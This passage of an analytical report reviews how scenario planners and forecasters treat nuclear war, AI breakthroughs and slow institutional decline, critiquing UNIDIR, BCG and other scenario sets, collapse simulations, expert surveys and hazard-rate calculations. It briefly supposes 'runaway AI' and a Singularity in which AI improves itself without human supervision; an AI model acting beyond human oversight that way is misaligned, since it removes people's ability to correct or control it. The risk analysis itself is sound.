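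"Arms race", from the Centre for Future Generations, comes closest to reflecting the fear that an AI breakthrough would provoke a war. In this scenario, Chinese leaders worry by 2028 that superhuman AI could let the United States intercept their missiles or disable them before launch. They propose that both countries pause military AI, but Washington refuses because it could not verify compliance.

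In the "Hot war" ending, China invades Taiwan. Both sides have largely automated their command structures, and retaliatory strikes begin within seconds. After China hits several American data centres, the United States strikes data centres in China. The story ends with the United States warning that it will treat another attack on its AI infrastructure as a first strike under nuclear rules.

In the other ending, "Multipolar world", China blockades Taiwan and threatens nuclear action unless the United States halts its secret AI work. The American president makes concessions, and both countries pause some military AI programmes. They cannot fully verify the truce, but they let outside inspectors into important data centres and chip factories. The truce survives several crises because neither country is willing to escalate on uncertain intelligence.

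The Centre for Future Generations originally assumed that the race would lead to acute conflict, but added a peaceful ending after outside experts suggested that the rivals might hold back. The branch point reflects this disagreement, and the think tank deliberately gave no probabilities for the endings.

### What planners filter out along the way

Planners start with more possibilities than they can describe, and the rules they use to choose among them can remove the shocks that matter most. UNIDIR began with 73 factors and asked experts to rate, from 0 to 3, how strongly each one directly influenced every other. That produced more than 5,000 pairs, and for over 2,200 of them at least one expert chose 0 while another chose 3. A workshop discussed 14 of the most disputed pairs, and the project team settled most of the others.

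The original list of factors included access to nuclear weapons technology and the combination of AI with other powerful technologies, such as cyber tools, but neither is among the final 20. UNIDIR also told participants to be creative but not to describe wild cards or improbable developments.

The 20 factors had 76 possible outcomes between them, which could combine in about 287 billion ways. The experts rated how well each pair of outcomes fitted together, and software searched for consistent combinations and grouped them into five scenarios. This is a sensible way to avoid contradictions, but a society in the middle of a breakdown is full of them. People may still trust their bank on the day its computers stop working, and exporters may still have contracts with ports that no longer exist. The method is therefore better at finding stable societies than sudden transitions between them.

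The Centre for Future Generations reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions. The answers can combine in 512 ways, and the Centre discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. One of the 16 factors it left out was whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. It judged that superintelligence would probably do so, so the factor did not need its own question.

That is a large assumption, because Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani give strong reasons to expect nuclear arsenals to survive even very advanced AI. The method does not compare a world where superintelligence breaks deterrence with one where it doesn't, although this is the experts' main disagreement.

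The think tank also ruled out scenarios in which the United States and China escalate an AI race without AI that greatly speeds up AI research. It thought governments would probably not make AI a security priority without such gains. But this excludes a race driven solely by a mistaken fear of a breakthrough, and Rendall and colleagues warn that unfounded fears could be dangerous too.

Three of the sets also associate slow decline with weaker innovation in a world of rival blocs. In "Separate Silos" (ODNI's *Scenario 4*), innovation withers because the blocs cannot attract foreign talent or work together. It also stalls in UNIDIR's "War and Peace", where two blocs fight proxy wars, and slows in BCG's "Battling Blocs". This is plausible for civilian technology, which benefits from open trade and research, but rivalry can speed up military research, as it did during the Cold War.

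If scenarios always pair decaying institutions with slow technology, readers never see institutional erosion and an AI breakthrough together, which was the most dangerous case in the earlier illustrative calculation. The "Arms race" scenario is an important exception because trust between governments collapses while AI improves quickly.

### The end of Global Trends

*Global Trends 2040* was the last edition of the series. The main task of the National Intelligence Council's Strategic Futures Group was to produce a new report every four years, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The 2025 edition had a draft, but Tulsi Gabbard, as director of national intelligence, eliminated the report.

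Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reported in August 2025 that Gabbard would close the group. She accused it and another unit of "injecting partisan priorities into intelligence projects". Her office said the draft broke professional standards to promote a political agenda. According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials said instead that some of the draft's contents, particularly on climate change, had hindered the Trump administration's message in support of fossil fuels.

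The intelligence agencies still publish a yearly threat review. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) covers AI, cyber attack, nuclear weapons and arms control, but focuses mainly on the next year. That horizon suits identifying possible triggers, such as a crisis over Taiwan, much better than slow drivers, which may hardly change in a year even when they matter greatly over twenty. The last edition of Global Trends is also a poor substitute, because it appeared before ChatGPT and the rapid AI progress that followed.

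### Reasons for leaving out extremes

Planners have good reasons to be cautious about extreme events. One is that a minister who finds a nuclear war or a machine takeover among the main scenarios may dismiss the whole exercise as science fiction, including its warnings about more likely problems.

Lang and colleagues leave out extreme, unlikely events because they are "incompatible with business planning". A company can find a second supplier in case a trade war starts, but it can do little to prepare for the destruction of most of its customers.

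Planners also have little basis for describing such worlds in detail. BCG estimates 20 indicators for each scenario, including working hours and health spending. Nobody could do this with any confidence for the years after a large nuclear war, when even estimates of famine deaths depend heavily on assumptions about trade. Vivid detail can make such a future seem more certain, although each added detail makes that exact story less likely.

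The main criticism is that leaving out extreme scenarios can hide most of the expected loss. Suppose the main scenarios in a set have a combined 97 per cent chance of happening and would kill 2 million people on average, while a nuclear war omitted from the set has a 3 per cent chance and would kill 2 billion. The main scenarios contribute about 1.9 million expected deaths and the war contributes 60 million, so the set leaves out about 97 per cent of the expected deaths.

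This criticism applies much more to governments than to companies. Governments control nuclear weapons, decide how quickly their forces would launch, and can keep hotlines open. They need to know which of these measures would help in an extreme case, even if nobody can describe its aftermath precisely.

A long horizon also makes the omission harder to defend. If the chance of nuclear war were only 0.5 per cent a year, the cumulative chance between 2025 and 2100 would be about 31 per cent. Visions 2100 accepts that foresight "must also consider extreme situations", but it sketches nuclear winter in a footnote "without elaborating", alongside a giant solar storm, a huge volcanic eruption and a sharp rise in sea level. It presents the scenario of armed blocs as the likely result of present trends. Peace in that scenario depends on nuclear deterrence continuing to work, an assumption the main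 text never tests.

Adding shocks to ordinary scenarios is a reasonable compromise, but what planners learn depends on which shock they pair with which scenario. BCG lists ten possible shocks, including a pathogen that infects 90 per cent of humanity, but not nuclear war. It describes four in detail, each in only one scenario. For example, it places the "Singularity", in which AI surpasses human reasoning and rapidly improves itself without people, in "AI Abundance", a world that already has strict international rules for AI. "Battling Blocs" would be a harder test, because its rival governments would have reasons to hide their own progress and fear each other's.

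BCG uses "Battling Blocs" to explore a war in space. It warns that interference with satellites could escalate quickly if a country feared losing its early-warning systems, which is close to Acton's argument about entanglement. But BCG then discusses the effects on navigation, farming and finance, and never considers whether that country might use nuclear weapons.

### BCG's assumption after the progress of 2026

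"AI Abundance", one of the scenarios BCG published in April 2026, begins with an "explosive rise" of AI, and output per hour in rich countries then grows by 5.7 per cent a year until 2050. BCG treats the Singularity as a shock and, like its other shocks, leaves it out of the main scenarios. BCG calls it "not very likely" but gives no probability.

Events since April do not amount to a Singularity by BCG's definition, because people still supervise AI research. But the speed-up METR found at Anthropic is evidence of a process that could lead to one if nothing slows it down.

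BCG's judgement that a Singularity is "not very likely" also has to hold for 24 years. If it means less than a 10 per cent chance by 2050, the average hazard rate has to stay below about 0.44 per cent a year. That looks much too low after the progress of 2026. Even a 2 per cent chance each year gives a chance of about 38 per cent by 2050. A Singularity therefore belongs among the main scenarios, even though its date and consequences are very uncertain.

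Some of BCG's dates also look late. In "AI Abundance", major cyber attacks on hospitals and power grids begin in 2032, but companies were already warning of imminent AI-enabled attacks in August 2026. BCG discusses a threat to encryption from quantum computers, but by December AI models had found weaknesses in some internet cryptography. No attack on that scale has happened, so 2032 could still prove right, but the means to carry one out are developing quickly.

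"Take-off", the fast path that the think tank Centre for Future Generations finished in April 2025, has been a better guide so far. In it, AI doubles the pace of improvement in algorithms at leading American laboratories by mid-2026, while their overall progress is 1.5 times as fast. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is 1.9 times the earlier rate, though it measures progress differently. The "Plateau" scenario, in which progress levels off by late 2026, has not come true. The exercise has ten endings and gives no probabilities, so one path was likely to match events fairly well, and the match is little evidence of whether the later stages of "Take-off" will happen.

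Faster AI progress makes BCG's choice of where to put the Singularity more important, though it does not by itself make nuclear war likely. A revised set of scenarios would need a main scenario in which self-improving AI arrives while rival blocs distrust each other and cannot verify what the other side has built.

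## What models and forecasts say about shocks and slow decline

Scenario planners rarely give probabilities, but some researchers have tried to quantify the long-run future by simulating collapse and recovery and by asking panels of experts how likely particular disasters are. The simulations show which assumptions lead to collapse but not how likely it is, because the modellers chose the inputs that cause it. The experts estimated the probability of events such as the use of nuclear weapons or mass death, not of civilisational breakdown. Neither method settles whether a sudden shock or a slow decline is the greater danger.

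### Undheim's model of the world to 2075

Trond Arne Undheim, who compared five long-running scenario projects, also helped build a model that combines several catastrophes. *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* (Undheim and Ahmad, 2024) projects 19 indicators of technology, society, ecology, health, the economy and governance from 2025 to 2075. The projections describe five scenarios: a long boom that ends in a crash, a climate catastrophe, runaway AI, synthetic organisms that escape from laboratories, and a world war.

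The model extends each indicator's past trend and changes the indicator's growth rate when a shock arrives. A strong shock changes the rate by 50 per cent, a medium one by 30 per cent and a weak one by up to 10 per cent. The length of a crisis is based on the Great Depression, and its effects are assumed to last about a decade and to be worst in the first five to seven years. In the model, the economy recovers from any single catastrophe within about 25 years, but if several strike close together around 2050, it does not recover by 2075.

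This contrast arises largely because a shock is assumed only to slow growth in most of the single scenarios, but to make it negative in the combined ones, with "minimal rebound" until 2075. An economy whose growth falls from 3 to 1.5 per cent a year is still 45 per cent larger after 25 years, while one that shrinks by 3 per cent a year is 53 per cent smaller.

Undheim and Ahmad also model a "monster" scenario, in which all the disasters happen together and multiply the damage by between 1.1 and 1.3. They assumed this multiplier rather than estimating it from past crises. In the example, a factor of 1.3 would turn a decline of 3 per cent a year into 3.9 per cent, leaving the economy 63 per cent smaller.

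The number of catastrophes needed to cause a lasting collapse also depends on how strongly they are assumed to interact. When Undheim and Ahmad assumed that two simultaneous catastrophes do twice the damage of one, it took five to seven to produce severe effects. They conclude that with stronger interaction, "two or more" are enough to put humanity on a path towards extinction. However, their model measures only economic growth and decline, and they acknowledge that even the monster scenario does not reach extinction.

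### The world war of 2055

In the world-war scenario, growth continues as before until a war begins in 2055. All the indicators then decline, and by 2070 mass starvation from nuclear winter has cut world output to 80 per cent below its 2025 level. Output barely returns to that level by 2075, because governments across the industrialised world have collapsed.

The dates are hard to believe. The world economy would have to grow by about 38 per cent a year to climb back to its 2025 level from a fifth of it in five years, far faster than West Germany or Japan grew after 1945. The famine also comes too late, 15 years after the nuclear war, when climate models put the worst harvests within a few years. The version in the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Extinction Scenarios for 2075* is more plausible on this point, since nuclear winter and a sudden fall in population follow within three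 months.

The model also provides little information about AI as a cause of war. Undheim and Ahmad combine runaway AI with synthetic biology, runaway AI with climate catastrophe, and a collapse of globalisation with a crisis of governance. None of these pairs AI with war. The only scenario that includes both is the monster scenario, in which China's invasion of Taiwan in 2055 grows into a global war fought with AI weapons. So much else goes wrong in that scenario that it cannot show how much AI contributed.

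Undheim and Ahmad also do not estimate how likely catastrophes are to coincide. If five independent catastrophes each had a 0.5 per cent chance of starting in any year, the chance that a second would start within five years of the first would be about 10 per cent. It would be higher if the first made the others more likely, as a war over Taiwan might do by ending cooperation on laboratory safety.

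The model illustrates the danger of simultaneous disasters rather than measuring it, but its premise is still reasonable, because such disasters leave fewer countries able to help the others recover.

Undheim also surveyed 145 people about these risks. *Scenarios 2075* (Undheim, 2023) reports that they did not consider 2075 a relevant date for human extinction, but were already strongly concerned about 2225 and beyond. Biotechnology and AI worried them most, especially in combination. Undheim calls them experts, but the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Stanford Cascading Risk Study* says he was looking for students, activists and executives as well as scientists and futurists. The survey included summaries of five extinction scenarios, which may have influenced what they worried about. Their answers about extinction do not show how likely they thought a breakdown was by 2075.

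### A thousand years of simulated collapse

Astrobiologists study collapse to learn how long a technological civilisation would stay detectable from other stars. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulated ten possible futures for humanity, with 200 runs of 1,000 years for each.

Each civilisation in the simulation starts with a stock of resources and uses up a fixed amount every year. It collapses when the stock runs out or when a random catastrophe occurs, which is equally likely every year. The civilisation then lies dormant, typically for several decades, and restarts with part of its original stock. Blanco and colleagues vary most of the inputs slightly between runs but keep the yearly chance of catastrophe the same.

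In three futures, civilisation survived the full 1,000 years in most or all runs. In the other seven it collapsed every time. Simple arithmetic on the inputs predicts many of these results:

| Future | Chance of catastrophe each year | Years until resources first run out | Average result of the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Age | 0 | Never | No collapses |
| Transhumanism | 0.05% | 25,000 | No collapse in about two-thirds of runs |
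| Sword of Damocles | 0.5% | 1,600 | About 4.5 collapses, the first after roughly 200 years |
| Deus Ex Machina | 0 | 692 | About 1.5 collapses, the first after 689 years |
| Living with the Land | 0 | 240 | About 6.6 collapses, and active only 38% of the time |

In "Living with the Land", civilisation starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It lies dormant for 100 years, restarts with 60 units and collapses again 24 years later. Repeating this cycle for the rest of the 1,000 years gives 384 active years, or 38 per cent, which matches the simulation results.

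Two similar futures, "Golden Age" and "Out of Eden", never collapse because Blanco and colleagues set both the hazard and the use of resources to zero. They describe their values for collapse and recovery as consistent assumptions that do not come from observation, so the collapse of seven futures out of ten does not imply a 70 per cent chance of collapse. The ten futures come from an earlier paper of the same name, *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024), which gave them no probabilities and deliberately left out human extinction. Only three of the ten involved collapse in that paper.

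Blanco and colleagues also tested which inputs matter most. The rate at which civilisation uses resources and the share it regains after a collapse usually had the largest effects, and small changes near a threshold could make a big difference. The hazard rate mattered most only in "Sword of Damocles". They conclude that a civilisation's fate depends more on design than on luck, and suggest that using fewer resources may be at least as important as preventing catastrophes.

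That conclusion depends heavily on the set-up. Five of the ten futures have no random catastrophes, so chance plays almost no part in them. New discoveries never add to resources, so any future that uses them quickly enough is certain to collapse. Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that asteroid mining or nuclear fusion could change this.

The simulation also treats shocks and decline separately. A civilisation with one year of resources left faces the same chance of catastrophe as one with centuries of supplies, although scarcity could make war more likely. The simulation counts a civilisation as active whenever it has resources, even if it has lost most of its technology. A society could therefore suffer a lasting breakdown, in the sense used here, and still count as active.

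### What current forecasts measure

Forecasters can use their judgement where a model has no good data, but their answers depend on the exact question. In November and December 2025, the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, asked 447 strategists and foresight practitioners what they expected to happen within ten years (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026, *Welcome to 2036*).

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a spring 2024 survey about a nuclear catastrophe. The respondents were 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run that survey, asked another panel about AI disasters and reported the answers in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. A separate study in late 2025 questioned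 272 AI experts using the Delphi method, which seeks agreement through repeated rounds of questions.

| Event | Panel | By | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A world war among great powers | Aylward and colleagues | 2036 | More than 40% of respondents expect it |
| Any use of nuclear weapons by a state or terrorist group | Aylward and colleagues | 2036 | 22% of respondents expect it |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people within five years | Williams and colleagues | 2045 | Median probability of 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters |
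| AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | Forecasting Research Institute | 2050 | Median probability of 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters |
| An AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | Forecasting Research Institute | 2100 | Median expert probability of 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid |
| A catastrophe from any cause kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | Forecasting Research Institute | 2100 | Median expert probability of 15% if AI progress is rapid |
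| An AI risk causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of losses or civilisation-wide intangible harm | Delphi study | 2030 | Average probability above 10% for each of 18 risks out of 24 |

The Atlantic Council's figures show the share of respondents who expect an event, not how probable they think it is. If all 447 respondents raised their estimate of the chance of a world war from 45 to 55 per cent, the share expecting one could rise from zero to 100 per cent. The fall in the share expecting nuclear use, from 48 to 22 per cent in a year, could therefore reflect a large change in opinion or small changes by many people who were close to undecided.

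War, nuclear use and mass death are also different events. Respondents were much more likely to expect a world war than nuclear use, so many must think the great powers could fight without using nuclear weapons. A single nuclear weapon used against ships at sea would count as nuclear use but might kill few people.

Ten million deaths would not necessarily bring civilisation down. The smallest war in Xia and colleagues' study directly killed more people than that, and most of the world could have kept functioning. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would be much more likely to cause a breakdown, but might not if the survivors kept trade and government working.

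### How far to trust the forecasts

The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) points out that disagreement among forecasters gives some idea of how uncertain an estimate is. The middle half of the nuclear experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues gave answers between 1 and 18.5 per cent. The superforecasters have better records, but mostly on questions about the next few months, and nobody has shown that they can forecast rare disasters decades ahead.

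Earlier forecasts are hard to judge by their results. In 2005, 79 security experts gave a median estimate of 20 per cent for the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack happened, but there was an 80 per cent chance of that outcome even if the estimate was right.

Among the nuclear experts and superforecasters, the median participant would not change their forecast of nuclear catastrophe if missile submarines became easier to detect. This fits the view that states would adapt, but participants disagreed about whether easier detection would raise or lower the risk, and they answered before the AI advances of 2026.

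The median expert thought nuclear risk would fall by 20 per cent if the five main nuclear powers jointly assessed the dangers of AI in nuclear command and suspended the use of high-risk models there. The median superforecaster expected a reduction of only 7 per cent.

The AI panel's answers depend strongly on the speed of progress. In its slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. AI already leads a substantial share of research at Anthropic, so the slow scenario looks increasingly unlikely, but robots are still far from having the physical abilities that the rapid scenario assumes. The 10 per cent figure for the rapid scenario covers all AI-related catastrophes, so the share due to AI and nuclear war could be much smaller.

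In the Delphi study, a disaster can count as catastrophic because of financial losses alone. A cyber attack just over ten times as costly as NotPetya would meet the threshold even if it killed no one. The study's high probabilities of catastrophe are therefore compatible with a low probability of civilisational breakdown.

Some forecasts concern slow decline. The median AI expert gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of the eight largest democracies among the top ten economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. In the Atlantic Council survey, 71 per cent expected the United Nations to lose influence by 2036. Respondents who expected democracy to keep declining were also less confident that the great powers would avoid war. Many evidently thought that slow decline and sudden war were connected, though this does not prove that one causes the other.

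### Nuclear risk over 50 years

Analysts can use a hazard rate to compare a brief danger with a slow one. If the chance of nuclear war is a constant 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is about 22 per cent.

If an AI breakthrough raises the hazard rate to 2 per cent for ten years and countermeasures then bring it back to 0.5 per cent, the chance of war over the 50 years rises to 33 per cent. If there is no breakthrough, but failing institutions raise the rate steadily from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent over the same period, the chance is about 39 per cent.

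| Hazard rate over 50 years | Chance of nuclear war | Chance of breakdown if one war in five causes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% throughout | 22% | 4% |
| 2% for one decade, 0.5% otherwise | 33% | 7% |
| Steady rise from 0.5% to 1.5% | 39% | 8% |
| 5% for one decade, 0.5% otherwise | 51% | 10% |
| Steady rise from 0.5% to 1% | 31% | 6% |

All these inputs are illustrative. For comparison, the median expert put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at 5 per cent, or about 0.25 per cent a year, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent, or about 0.05 per cent a year. Those figures cover only wars that kill more than 10 million people, so the hazard rate for nuclear war of any size should be higher.

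The result depends on how much each danger raises the hazard rate and for how long. A decade at 2 per cent adds 1.5 percentage points in each of ten years, or 15 points in total. The steady rise to 1.5 per cent adds an average of half a point in each of 50 years, or about 25 points. To match that, the hazard rate during the decade would have to be nearly 3 per cent a year. If the steady rise ends at 1 per cent, the decade at 2 per cent is worse.

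Which scenario looks worse can also depend on the time horizon. If the dangerous decade comes first, the chance of war within 20 years is 22 per cent, against 13 per cent for the slow rise. A government would therefore worry more about the breakthrough if it looked 20 years ahead, but more about the decline if it looked 50 years ahead. After 50 years of slow decline, the next generation also inherits a hazard rate three times as high as at the start.

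### Why the risks do not simply add up

In the same example, the dangerous decade raises the 50-year chance of war by 11 percentage points, and the steady rise to 1.5 per cent raises it by 17. Adding both to the original 22 per cent gives 50 per cent. But if the breakthrough quadruples whatever the hazard rate is at the time, the combined chance of war depends on when it happens. The chance is 49 per cent if the breakthrough comes in the first decade, when institutions are still fairly strong, and about 61 per cent if it comes in the last decade, when the rate has already nearly tripled.

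More than 10 percentage points of that 61 per cent exist only because the breakthrough and the decline happen together. Either stronger institutions or preventing the breakthrough would remove them, so they cannot be attributed to just one of the two causes.

Adding probabilities can also count the same disaster twice. In the Delphi study, 18 AI risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, which would add up to more than 180 per cent. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85 per cent. If the same few events would count under most of the 18 risks, the chance could be little more than 10 per cent.

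When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how much of the total risk of catastrophe came from AI, some experts replied that AI was becoming part of almost every path to disaster. A nuclear war that began with a false AI intelligence report could count as both an AI catastrophe and a nuclear one, so a government that added separate estimates for the two would count it twice.

In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert saw a 25 per cent chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought that an invasion would multiply the risk of nuclear catastrophe by about 2.3. With an overall risk of 5 per cent, the risk would be about 11.5 per cent if China invades and 2.8 per cent if it does not, and more than half of the total risk would come from cases with an invasion. This calculation is rough because the medians come from different groups of respondents. An invasion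 might also be partly a sign that relations had already broken down, so preventing it would not necessarily remove all of the added risk.

A shock can also make later disasters less likely. About 15 per cent of participants in that survey said they would lower their forecast of nuclear catastrophe if a weapon went off by accident, because the accident could alert people to the danger. The Cuban missile crisis offers some precedent. In 1963, the year after the crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and agreed with Britain to ban most nuclear tests.
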